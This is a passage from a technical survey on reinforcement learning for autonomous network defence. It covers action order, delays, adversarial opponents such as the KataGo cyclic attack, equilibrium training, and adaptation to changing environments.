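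Bates and colleagues trained 25 defenders for each combination of network size, reward function and action order, and tested each for 1,000 episodes. The best possible score under red-first order is 0.9, since the defender can't stop an attack that has already happened. Under blue-first order it is 0, but only if the defender has decoys. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) explain in *Less is more?*, an earlier version of the study, that a decoy can stop the attack before it succeeds, whereas restoring alone leaves the best score at 0.9.

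Despite its name, the third order is random only in the first step. The simulator picks that step's order at random and then alternates between red-first and blue-first. The attacker therefore gets two moves in a row, last in one step and first in the next, and then the defender gets two. The table shows average ground truth scores over all network sizes, with decoys available. It omits a fifth reward function, a conventional mix of penalties, because the paper gives conflicting averages for it.

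| Reward per step | Red-first (PPO) | Blue-first (PPO) | Random (PPO) | Random (DQN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if no machine is compromised | 0.90 | 0.27 | 6.91 | 1.42 |
| +1 if none is compromised, −1 if all are | 0.90 | 0.61 | 4.50 | 1.23 |
| −1 if all machines are compromised | 9.31 | 9.01 | 12.54 | 9.44 |
| −1 for each compromised machine | 4.13 | 2.98 | 11.75 | 9.30 |

These defenders always faced the order they had trained on, so the study measures how hard it is to learn to defend under an uncertain order. A high score in the "random" columns doesn't mean that a policy failed to transfer. The MiniCAGE experiment, by contrast, tests what happens when the order in deployment differs from the one in training.

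With PPO, every reward function did worse under random order. Much of this again seems to be a failure of training, since a good policy clearly exists but most runs didn't reach it. In the 50-machine network, defenders trained with the +1 reward averaged 27 compromised machines under random order, but the best of the 25 runs averaged 0.94. DQN produced good policies far more often with either of the rewards for a clean network. It still did badly with the other two rewards, so the difficulty depends partly on the combination of order, algorithm and reward.

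The order also changes how informative a reward is. Without decoys, a blue-first defender can earn the +1 only when the attacker does nothing, which happens on one step in ten. In the 50-machine network, switching from red-first to blue-first order raised the average score of PPO defenders from 0.90 to 12.68, with the same reward function and two actions.

These defenders' actions fit the explanation suggested above for MiniCAGE. Defenders with the +1 reward and access to decoys restored a machine in all 100 steps of an episode under red-first order, but placed a decoy in more than 99 steps under blue-first order. Bates and colleagues didn't test either group under the other order, but a defender that almost never restores anything would probably struggle if the attacker acted first. They recommend randomising the order by default when evaluating defenders. The MiniCAGE results suggest that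 this is sensible for testing, but that training on random order needs more care.

### Race conditions and games with an explicit order

Researchers can also build an order of actions into a simulator by accident. Many multi-agent environments collect one action from every agent and treat them as simultaneous, but the program still processes them one at a time. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020), which introduces a library of multi-agent environments, gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, who both try to step into the same square. If the program always processes Alice first, she gets the square, and Bob has acted on an observation that was already out of date. This is what programmers call a race condition, because the result depends on the agents' positions in a list.

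In *Agent Environment Cycle Games*, Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) reported a bug that had gone unnoticed for years in a published version of Cleanup, a game in which agents clean a polluted river so that apples will grow. Each agent fires a cleaning beam that stops at the first dirty tile it meets. Suppose one dirty tile is behind another, and one agent is in line with both tiles while the other is in line with only the nearer one. If the agent in line with only the nearer tile fires first, it cleans that tile, and the other agent's beam then reaches and cleans the farther one. If they fire in the opposite order, the farther tile stays dirty. Swapping the agents' labels was enough to change the outcome, even when their positions and actions stayed the same.

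The order of events can slow learning even when there is no bug. In Pursuit, eight pursuers try to surround 30 randomly moving evaders, and each pursuer that helps with a capture receives a reward of 5. The original program moved the evaders after the pursuers but before it checked for captures, so an evader could escape just after the pursuers had trapped it. The reward for a good move therefore depended partly on luck. Terry and colleagues switched two lines of code so that the program checked for captures before moving the evaders. Over four training runs, the average reward rose by 22% with a variant of DQN and by 16% with PPO.

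Their proposed remedy is a model in which agents always act one at a time, the Agent Environment Cycle game. When agent i takes action a in state s, a next-agent function gives the probability that agent j moves next:

ν(s, i, a, j)

The environment is also an agent, numbered 0, and random events happen on its turn. Each action can produce a partial reward for every agent, so a researcher can see whose move a reward came from. In this form, swapping the order in MiniCAGE changes only ν. In an ordinary MDP for the defender, the same swap changes the transition probabilities, where it's easy to overlook.

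Terry and colleagues prove that the model can represent any game with simultaneous moves. The agents take turns committing to hidden actions, and the environment then resolves all the actions at once, so one simultaneous step with N agents becomes N + 1 turns. Conversely, the usual simultaneous-move model can represent turn-based games by recording in the state whose turn it is. The two models can therefore represent the same games, though the turn-based one can run more slowly when there are thousands of agents. Its benefit is that the programmer has to specify the order of turns.

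The programmer also has to decide what each agent sees before it moves. In PettingZoo, an agent receives a fresh observation at the start of its turn. A MiniCAGE defender that moved second under this rule could see the attacker's latest move before responding, as far as its sensors allowed, so its task would be easier than the one McFadden and colleagues set. The model makes the assumed ν explicit, but a defender trained under a single ν still depends on it.

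### Acting while the world moves

Under red-first order, the attacker makes one move between the defender's observation and the moment the defender's action takes effect. On a real network, far more can happen in that interval because sensors take time to report, the policy takes time to compute an action, and restoring a machine may take minutes.

Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the simplest case, in which the agent takes exactly one time step to choose an action. Meanwhile, the environment continues under the action chosen in the previous step. The state s alone then lacks the Markov property, because the next state also depends on that previously chosen action.

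The cure is to include the pending action in the state. Let a be the pending action and u the one that the agent is now choosing. The new state is the pair (s, a), and it changes as follows:

P(s′, a′ | s, a, u) = p(s′ | s, a) if a′ = u, and 0 otherwise

The environment moves according to the pending action a, and the agent's newly chosen action u becomes the next pending action. The pair of state and pending action contains everything needed to predict the next pair, so this is an ordinary MDP, and standard algorithms apply. Ramstedt and Pal prove that a policy interacting with this MDP turn by turn produces the same process as one acting in the original environment in real time. The MDP is also identical to one in which every action arrives one step late, so an agent that takes one step to choose an action faces the same problem as an agent whose commands take one step to arrive.

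Suppose an agent is defending a network and its commands take three steps to arrive. It sees a compromised server and orders a restore. The server still looks compromised for the next three steps, so a policy that responds only to the current observation orders three more restores, each with a penalty of 1. An agent whose state included the pending commands could tell that a restore was already pending.

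Even with the right state, learning can be slower. A new choice affects neither the current reward nor the next state. It only determines the action after that, so a learning algorithm needs two updates instead of one to connect a choice with its consequences. Ramstedt and Pal found that Soft Actor-Critic, then a leading algorithm for continuous control, did worse in real time than when the environment waited for it to choose an action. Part of the dynamics is known, since the chosen action always becomes the pending one. Their own version uses this knowledge, and it outperformed Soft Actor-Critic in both settings.

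For a constant delay of h steps, the state has to hold h pending actions:

(s, a₁, a₂, …, aₕ)

The number of possible action sequences grows quickly with the length of the delay. CAGE 2 has 145 actions because each type of decoy has its own actions. With a delay of three steps, there are 145³ sequences, or about 3 million, for every state of the computer network. The 53 actions that McFadden and colleagues count in MiniCAGE would give about 149,000. A neural network has to generalise to nearly all of these sequences from a small sample, although it doesn't need a separate entry for each one.

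*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) measured how delays affected two strong algorithms of the time on four simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. Delaying either the actions or the observations by up to 20 steps lowered the return by a similar amount. The agents tolerated late rewards much better, and in most tasks performance fell significantly only when the delay reached about 100 steps. This is probably because a late reward complicates learning but still lets the policy act on current observations. As in Yawning Titan, the agents trained under the same conditions as the test, so the results show how well agents perform after training with a delay, but not how they would perform if the delay first appeared after training.

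### Delays that vary

On a real network, delays are rarely constant, and the agent usually can't tell in advance how long the next one will be. A common solution is to hold every action back until the longest expected delay has passed, which makes the delay constant so that the methods above apply. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) takes this approach. But the agent then always reacts as slowly as it would in the worst case, even if most actions could have arrived immediately.

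Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2026), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, prepare for several possible delays by having the agent send a table of actions instead of a single action. A small program at the receiving end picks the entry that matches the delay. The first row is for a message that arrives after one step, the second for one that arrives after two, and so on. Each row also contains actions for the steps after arrival, in case no newer message comes. For example, if a message sent at step 17 arrives at step 20, the program uses the third row. It applies the first action in that row at step 20 and, if no newer message has arrived, the second at step 21 and the third at step 22. It discards any message that arrives too late for the table or after a newer one.

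In MiniCAGE, for example, a defender could send an instruction to remove the attacker's access if the message arrives within one step and to restore the machine if it takes longer. The defender doesn't need to know the delay when it decides. This example is hypothetical, because Wikman and colleagues tested their method on simulated walking robots.

Even with the table, the agent doesn't know which of its earlier messages are still in transit, so the problem remains partially observable. The accompanying algorithm, ACDA, estimates which earlier actions the system will carry out and uses them to predict a range of states in which the new action might arrive. It does this best when successive delays are similar, as they were when Wikman and colleagues recorded them on a WiFi network. With both recorded and artificial delays, ACDA earned higher average returns than earlier methods in all but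 one of the benchmarks, where it came within a standard deviation of the best constant-delay method. But it needs a program on the controlled system that can measure delays and store actions, and a defender may not have one on every machine.

### Delays that come from thinking

Large neural networks also cause delays. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* divides the regret of an agent acting in real time into three parts. The first comes from having to learn and explore, as in any environment. The second comes from inaction, when the environment uses a default action because the agent has none ready. The third comes from delay, because each action responds to an old state.

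Suppose a network takes ten frames of a video game to choose an action. If it starts each choice only after finishing the one before, it controls one frame in ten. If ten copies of the network run in parallel, each starting one frame after the last, an action is ready for every frame. However, each action still responds to a picture that is ten frames old, and adding more hardware does not shorten this delay.

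How much the remaining delay matters depends on how predictable the environment is. Let p be the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. The lower bound on the regret from a delay of k steps grows with 1 − pᵏ. In a deterministic environment, p is 1 and the bound is zero, because the agent can learn to predict the state in which its action will take effect. If p is 0.95 and k is 10, 1 − pᵏ is about 0.4.

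Experiments with real-time versions of video games support this analysis. In Tetris, agents that chose one action at a time played no better than random once their networks reached a million parameters, while running staggered copies kept networks of up to a billion parameters useful. In Krull, a predictable Atari game, agents with long delays could still beat human scores. They had much more trouble in Boxing, another Atari game, where the opponent behaves randomly. Defending against a human intruder is probably more like Boxing, in which case running more copies of a slow model would help only up to a point.

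Some agents can also choose their own delay. *Finding the Time to Think* studies agents that can either react at once or search for a better move while the game continues. In Pac-Man, Snake and a real-time version of Tetris, the agent chooses how long to plan, from one to four frames. While it plans, a fast policy supplies actions, which the planner includes in its search so that it plans from the situation in which its move will take effect. This is the same idea as adding pending actions to the state.

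Deciding how long to think also takes time, which could lead to an endless regress. To avoid this, a small network that runs far faster than the search makes the decision. PPO trains this network on the outcomes of games, while the planner stays fixed. In Pac-Man, Snake and Tetris, every option uses an average of 32 simulated continuations per frame, so any advantage comes from the timing. The experiments also include versions of Hex and Go in which the board stays the same while a player thinks, but that player's clock runs down.

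The adaptive agent beat agents with a fixed planning time in all five games. In training, every search took exactly the planned number of frames. In a modest test of mismatched timing, the game and the agent ran on separate graphics processors, where the search time varied slightly, and the agent still performed well without retraining.

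## What happens when the opponent is not the one the agent trained against?

In the action-order experiments, the attacker's strategy stayed the same and only its timing changed. Real attackers can also change their strategy, and they have a reason to do so when a defence works.

### A fixed opponent becomes part of the environment

Let ρ(b | s) be the probability that the attacker takes action b in state s, and let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability of the next state given both sides' actions. If ρ never changes, the two combine into

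P(s′ | s, a) = Σ ρ(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over the attacker's actions. The attacker no longer appears on the left-hand side, so the defender faces ordinary transition dynamics and standard algorithms apply. An attacker with a plan or a memory fits too, as long as the state includes it. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, describe this as the usual setup in the field. Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, make the dependence explicit by writing the attacker's program into the transition function.

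The optimal policy for these dynamics is a best response to the attacker ρ, so no other policy scores higher against ρ. The policy may do badly against a different attacker, because training never penalised mistakes in situations that ρ didn't create.

Suppose an agent trains at rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. "Always paper" wins 40% of games and loses 30%, so it averages 0.1 a game. "Always rock" averages 0 and "always scissors" averages −0.1, so "always paper" is the best response. If the opponent switches to playing only scissors, "always paper" loses every game. Choosing each move at random with equal probability averages 0 against any opponent, so "always paper" does better on average only if the chance that the opponent has switched is below 1 in 11.

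### The B-line and Meander attackers

MiniCAGE comes with two scripted attackers. B-line heads for the critical server as directly as it can, while Meander tries to take over the whole network on the way there. McFadden and colleagues trained defenders against each attacker and against a mixture of the two. The defender always moved first. The table gives average scores with 95% confidence intervals.

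| Attacker in training | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander | Tested against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 (−20.9 to −17.2) | −104.1 (−120.7 to −87.6) | −61.4 (−70.5 to −52.3) |
| Meander | −79.0 (−97.2 to −60.9) | −61.0 (−74.7 to −47.3) | −70.2 (−83.5 to −56.9) |
| Mixture | −40.2 (−47.1 to −33.4) | −79.2 (−86.5 to −71.9) | −60.2 (−65.8 to −54.7) |

The defender trained against B-line scores −19.0 against B-line and −104.1 against Meander. About half of that 85-point drop comes from the mismatch, since the defender trained against Meander scores 43 points higher against it, at −61.0. The rest comes from Meander being the harder attacker for these defenders. Against B-line, the Meander-trained defender scores 60 points lower than the B-line-trained one, and its score there is also lower than its score against Meander.

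McFadden and colleagues conclude that the mixture-trained defender outperforms the B-line-trained and Meander-trained defenders, both against the attacker each had not seen and against the mixture. The results for unseen attackers support this. The mixture-trained defender scores −40.2 against B-line, where the Meander-trained defender scores −79.0, and −79.2 against Meander, where the B-line-trained defender scores −104.1. The intervals don't overlap in either case. Against the mixture, however, it leads the B-line-trained defender by only 1.2 points, and one interval lies entirely inside the other. Mixed training seems to have evened out the losses without clearly reducing their average. The mixture-trained defender's worst result, −79.2, is also no better than the Meander-trained defender's, −79.0.

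Other defenders have done much better against both scripts. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) reports a defender that scored −15.93 against B-line in CAGE 2 after training on Meander, and −20.76 against Meander after training on B-line. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) reports scores of −14.9 against B-line and −16.8 against Meander for KEEP, a defender built on a graph neural network. The setups differ, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the table, but they suggest that the trade-off between the two attackers in MiniCAGE comes largely from how those defenders trained, since one policy can handle both scripts.

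### Attacking a frozen policy

If a deployed policy stays fixed, an attacker can likewise treat it as part of the environment and train a best response to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go-playing program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

KataGo picks moves with a neural network and a tree search, and it plays better when it searches more positions per move. Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an attacker by having it play against the frozen program. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The attacker first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones once it won often enough.

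The first attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a hard-coded rule and trained the attacker again. The retrained attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This "cyclic" attack won more than 97% of games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

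Both attackers beat KataGo but lose to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Human experts have learned the cyclic attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

### Defending KataGo

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games from positions typical of the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the resulting networks and two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

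| Defence | Against known attacks | Against an attacker trained on the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Training from attack positions | Never lost to the original cyclic attack | Lost 91% of games (512 positions searched per move) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a low single-digit percentage | Lost 81% (512 positions) |
| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% to the original attack (512 positions) | Lost 78% (65,536 positions) |

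The attack that won 91% of games used a new strategy. It led KataGo to give up two stones to set up capturing one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions made the recapture illegal. Training this attacker took 6% as much computation as training the KataGo network it beat. This attack was less effective when KataGo searched more, but the cyclic attack still worked. After the developer added positions from the newer attacks to KataGo's training, another cyclic attacker won 56% of games against KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move.

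The nine rounds of training partly protected KataGo. The new attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, but the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536. Each attacker in the series surrounded a ring in a slightly different way, and KataGo had to learn each variant almost from scratch, although human players barely notice the differences.

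Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so faster attack methods might let a program train on enough variants to remove the weakness. Researchers have continued to use the attack as a test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), for example, uses it to examine how well a newer type of network handles patterns that span the whole board.

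### What self-play and population training guarantee

KataGo learned by self-play, which should prepare a program for an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. The theory behind this expectation covers two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Every finite game of this type has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. It also has a value, the average score that an equilibrium strategy guarantees against any opponent. A policy's exploitability is how far below that value its average score falls against a best-responding opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0, "always paper" has exploitability 1, and playing each move a third of the time has exploitability 0.

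In plain self-play, the policy trains to score higher against a copy of itself, and the improved policy becomes the next opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the policy can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock indefinitely. In an idealised version called fictitious play, each player responds to the average of its opponent's past play. In two-player zero-sum games, these averages converge to an equilibrium.

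Practical systems depart from this ideal. They usually deploy the latest network, although the guarantee applies to the average. They find best responses only approximately, and they train mostly on positions reached by two similar players. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this last limitation explains the cyclic weakness, because a program that plays only its equal may never have to learn to judge a ring correctly.

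Population training uses a varied set of opponents, such as earlier versions of the policy or separately trained rivals. If a defender scores at least −50 against every member, it also averages at least −50 against an attacker that picks a member at random at the start of each episode. This guarantee doesn't cover an attacker from outside the population, or one that changes strategy partway through an episode. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) describes a strategy-changing attacker for CAGE 2 called RedSwitch, which starts as Meander and becomes B-line after a random number of steps. A defender could do well against Meander and B-line separately and still fail against RedSwitch.

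### Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) build the population systematically by adding the opponents that the current one handles worst. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, describe a loop that starts with a few attacker and defender policies:

1. Simulate every attacker against every defender and record the average payoffs in a matrix.
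2. Solve the matrix for an equilibrium, which gives each side a probability for each of its policies.
3. Train a new policy for each side as a best response to the other side's mixture, and add it to the pool.
4. Repeat until neither new policy improves on the current mixture.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both pools contain only rock. The best response is paper, so both sides add it. With only rock and paper available, the equilibrium is to always play paper. The best response to that is scissors, so both sides add it too. With all three moves in the pools, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. The loop then stops because no response improves on that.

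The MiniCAGE results can serve as a matrix for the second step, with three defenders and two attackers. If the game is treated as zero-sum, the defender's equilibrium strategy is to use the Meander-trained policy in 68% of episodes and the mixture-trained policy in the other 32%. The defender then averages about −66.7 against either attacker, compared with a worst case of −79.0 for the best single policy. This gain of about 12 points requires no further training, but it is uncertain because the intervals are wide. PSRO would next train a new attacker against this combination, and the defender's average could drop again.

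*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) explains that the double-oracle algorithm, on which PSRO builds, reaches an equilibrium of the full game when it uses exact best responses. Finding an exact best response on a large network is intractable, so developers train an approximate one. If that training misses a strong attack, the algorithm can stop too soon and make the defender look safer than it is.

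Payoff estimates are another source of error. If every entry in the matrix is within τ of its true value, an equilibrium computed from the estimates is guaranteed only to within 2τ. The widest interval in the MiniCAGE table extends about 18 points either side of the average, which as τ gives a margin of about 36 points, three times the gain from combining the two policies. More simulation would narrow the margin, but twenty policies per side make 400 pairs, and forty make 1,600. Lanier and colleagues prove a tighter bound that weights each error by how often the opponent's equilibrium strategy uses the opponent policy in that pair. They use this idea to choose which pairs to simulate, and they predict the others with a learned model.

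Cyber defence is also rarely exactly zero-sum. For example, Potteiger and colleagues penalize the defender for restoring machines but don't reward the attacker for causing those restores. An equilibrium in such a game ensures only that the attacker can't increase its own reward by changing strategy. An attacker with different aims, such as forcing needless restores, may do more damage than expected at equilibrium.

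Several groups have applied these methods to network defence. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) uses several training methods to propose best responses and shapes the rewards so that each response takes less time to learn. A poster from the engineering firm Frazer-Nash (2024) reports that a similar framework from BAE Systems made defenders less exploitable, though the developers did the evaluation themselves.

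### Adaptive attackers in network defence

Potteiger and colleagues recently trained attackers against two leading network defenders from CAGE 2, KEEP and CardiffUni, much as Wang and colleagues did in Go. CardiffUni, which won the original competition, has one policy for each of the two scripted attackers, B-line and Meander, and a hand-written rule to choose between them. An attacker's score is the share of time steps in which it disrupts the critical server. Both scripted attackers scored 0 against both defenders.

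On the original network, with no new actions, trained attackers scored 0.66 against the CardiffUni defender and 0 against KEEP. But the attacker scored 0.43 against KEEP when given a denial-of-service action, and 0.71 when given a stealthy exploit that KEEP detects 10% of the time instead of 95%.

These results depended heavily on how the attacker was rewarded. The attacker that trained against CardiffUni on the original network scored 0.03 when it was rewarded only for the damage that CAGE 2 normally counts. The attacker that scored 0.66 was also rewarded for progressing through the stages of an attack. Anyone who had tried only the first reward might have concluded that CardiffUni was robust. A trained attacker's score is a lower bound on how exploitable the defender is, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the defender is safe.

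Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP against its trained attackers and the two scripts. With both new abilities in use, its score against the trained attacker rose from −894.1 to −39.7, and attacker success fell from 0.63 to 0. Its score against B-line fell from −14.9 to −21.2. This is a large improvement with a small decline, but KEEP was tested against an attacker it had just trained on. KataGo also beat the attackers it had trained on, but then lost to new ones.

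Defenders in CAGE 4, a later challenge in which a team of agents protects a larger network, show similar weaknesses. Masukawa and colleagues used a language model to write attack strategies and trained it on the results. Its attacks lowered the returns of four leading defenders by an average of 628%, which would take a defender that normally scores −100 down to −728. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) adjusted the standard attacker's probabilities by hand, with no training, so that it took over machines faster and spent more time disrupting services. The losses of two reference defenders grew about sixfold, from −187 to −1,116 and from −136 to −843. This attacker is stronger as well as unfamiliar, so some of the damage would probably remain even if the defenders had trained against it.

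A natural response is to train both sides together. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) extends CAGE 4 so that attackers can learn too, on the assumption that real ones will develop countermeasures. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) trains both sides on attacks against a simulated humanoid robot's sensors and commands. Defences fixed specific failures, but later attacks got around those defences, for example by keeping a false sensor reading just below the defender's alarm threshold. The defended robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 test runs with attacks that stopped an undefended robot.

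### Playing safe or modelling the opponent

A minimax policy maximises its worst-case score across all possible opponents. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is an equilibrium strategy. It is most justified when attackers can practise against a copy of the defender, as they could with KataGo. The defender doesn't have to predict who will attack, and an attacker gains little from studying the policy.

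However, a minimax policy can miss easy gains. In rock-paper-scissors, it earns 0 on average against someone who always plays rock, while "always paper" would win every game. Real attackers have habits, limited tools and incomplete knowledge of the defence. A defender that treats them all as ideal opponents may restore machines and interrupt normal work to guard against attacks that nobody is attempting.

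The alternative is opponent modelling, in which the defender infers the attacker's strategy from its behaviour and responds to that. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* takes this approach in CAGE 2. The MiniCAGE results suggest that, if B-line and Meander were equally common, a defender that always knew which one it faced could use the matching specialist and average −40.0, 20 points better than the mixture-trained defender. Knowing the action order improved the score by less than 2 points. A defender that guessed the attacker at the start of each episode would need to be right only about 61% of the time to match the mixture-trained defender.

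That estimate assumes that the attacker isn't trying to mislead the defender. An attacker that could pass for B-line and then behave like Meander would face the wrong specialist every time, and the defender's average would be closer to −104. CardiffUni, the defender that failed on the original network, also relies on identifying its attacker. The attacker may have fooled the selection rule or beaten both specialists. KEEP differs from CardiffUni in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether modelling was the weakness.

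A defender can also limit how much it relies on its model of the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, it could play "always paper" in a fifth of games and the equilibrium strategy in the rest. It would then gain an average of 0.02 a game against the original opponent and lose an average of at most 0.2 a game against any other. How much it should rely on the model depends on how quickly attackers adapt, and there is little evidence on that from real networks. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning.

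## What can an agent do when the environment changes during deployment?

Other things besides an attacker's strategy can change while an agent is in use. Some changes are abrupt, such as a jammed wheel on a robot vacuum cleaner. Others are gradual, such as the wear on its brushes over a year. Changes can also recur, as when the owner puts down a rug every winter. After an abrupt change, the agent's old data mislead it immediately, while during a gradual change its recent data stay roughly accurate. When earlier conditions return, old data become useful again, and an agent that has discarded them must relearn how to handle the rug.

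### How much change an agent can keep up with

A non-stationary MDP is an MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities can differ from one episode to the next. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, measure the total amount of change with a variation budget:

Δ = Σ [max |r(m + 1, h) − r(m, h)| + max ‖P(m + 1, h) − P(m, h)‖₁]

Here r(m, h) and P(m, h) are the mean rewards and transition probabilities at step h of episode m. Each maximum is over all states and actions, and ‖·‖₁ is the L1 error from the simulation lemma. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, even a complete change in the environment adds at most 3 to the total for each step of an episode, 1 for the rewards and 2 for the probabilities. Many small changes can add up to the same total as one large change.

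Dynamic regret is the return that the agent misses by not having the best policy for each episode:

Regret = Σ [V*(m) − V(m)]

V*(m) is the best achievable expected return in episode m, and V(m) is the expected return of the policy the agent used. Ordinary regret compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole period, which is an easier standard when conditions change.

Mao and colleagues prove that with high probability the dynamic regret of their algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, is at most of the order of

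H × ∛(SAΔT²)

leaving out logarithms. There are S states and A actions, each episode lasts H steps, and the agent takes T steps altogether. The proof assumes that S and A are finite, that the agent sees the full state, that T is large, and that the designer knows Δ in advance. Mao and colleagues also show that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a factor of ∛H, apart from constants and logarithms.

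Dividing by T gives the average regret per step, H × ∛(SAΔ/T), which shrinks towards zero only if Δ grows more slowly than T. If the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, the bound never drops below some fixed loss per step. Because of the cube root, halving that loss requires change to be eight times slower. For a tiny task with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the bound guarantees an average loss below 0.1 per step only if complete upheavals are at least 120 million episodes apart, ignoring constants and logarithms. That figure is for the worst environment with a given Δ. Practical methods need far less time between changes because they assume something about what is likely to change.

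### Forgetting old data

RestartQ-UCB makes almost no such assumption. It works as follows:

1. Set the estimated value of every action to the highest return still possible, so that everything looks worth trying.
2. Always take the action with the highest estimate. Revise the estimates as rewards arrive, with a bonus for actions that the agent has rarely tried.
3. After a fixed number of episodes, discard all the estimates and start again.

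Frequent restarts keep the data fresh but require more time for relearning. The best number of restarts grows less than proportionally with the budget, so that eight times as much change requires four times as many restarts. If the budget is unknown, a second algorithm can try several restart schedules and favour those that earn more reward, but its guarantee is weaker.

A less drastic option is a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent data. But *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) shows that when the window spans a change, averaging the data from before and after it can produce a model in which some states look almost impossible to reach, even though they were easy to reach at every point in time. The paper proposes making the agent more optimistic about uncertain transitions to correct this.

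Both methods need rewards and the freedom to explore during deployment. After every restart, the vacuum cleaner would have to learn again not to drive off the top of the stairs.

### Detecting a change and switching policies

An agent can instead keep a separate policy for each set of conditions, or context, and switch between them. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an algorithm called MBCD:

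1. For each known context, a group of neural networks learns to predict the next state and reward.
2. After every step, MBCD compares how probable the actual outcome was under another context's model, p′, and under the current one, p. It adds the result to a running score for that other context, W ← max(0, W + log(p′/p)).
3. When a score passes a threshold, MBCD switches to that context's policy.
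4. An extra score tracks the possibility that no known model fits. If that score wins, MBCD creates a new model and a new policy, which starts as a copy of the current one.

If the threshold is 100 and a rug raises the score of the "rug" context by 5 per step on average, the robot switches after about 20 steps. A thin mat that raises the score by only 0.1 per step takes about 1,000 steps to detect. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens both delays.

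Alegre and colleagues tested MBCD on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with headwinds, faulty joints and changes of target speed. MBCD did no better than a comparable single-policy algorithm in the first contexts. It did better when earlier contexts returned, because it could switch back to the right policy within a few steps, whereas the other algorithm had overwritten its single policy in the meantime. MBCD also treated the headwind and normal conditions as one context, since the wind barely altered the dynamics and one policy could handle both.

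In each new context, the method needs a warm-up period before its scores are informative, and it needs rewards and exploration to train the new policy. An earlier method, context Q-learning, also has to be given the order in which contexts will occur, according to *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019). This approach is probably least suited to gradual change, because there is no obvious point at which brushes go from new to worn.

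### Inferring hidden conditions from recent history

A walking robot that steps onto ice has no time to collect rewards over several episodes. *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) does all the learning beforehand in simulation, in two training phases.

In the first training phase, the simulator varies friction, payload, motor strength and terrain. An encoder compresses 17 numbers describing these conditions into 8, and a base policy receives the 8 numbers along with the robot's state and previous action. PPO trains the encoder and the policy together. A real robot can't measure the 17 numbers, so in the second phase another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the 8 from the last half-second of states and actions. This is possible because the same motor command produces a different movement on ice than on concrete. The module trains on walks that use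 its own estimates. These are poor at first, so the training data include stumbles, which would be missing from recordings of a robot that always walked well.

On the real robot, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second while the base policy acts 100 times a second. The networks' weights stay fixed, and the robot needs no rewards or trial runs.

Kumar and colleagues tested this in simulation under conditions that went slightly beyond the training ranges and changed during each episode.

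| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base policy with the true 8 numbers | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| One policy trained to cope with all conditions, without estimates | 62.4% |
| Policy with estimates of the 17 physical quantities | 56.5% |
| Estimate tuned on 40,000 samples from the test environment | 41.7% |

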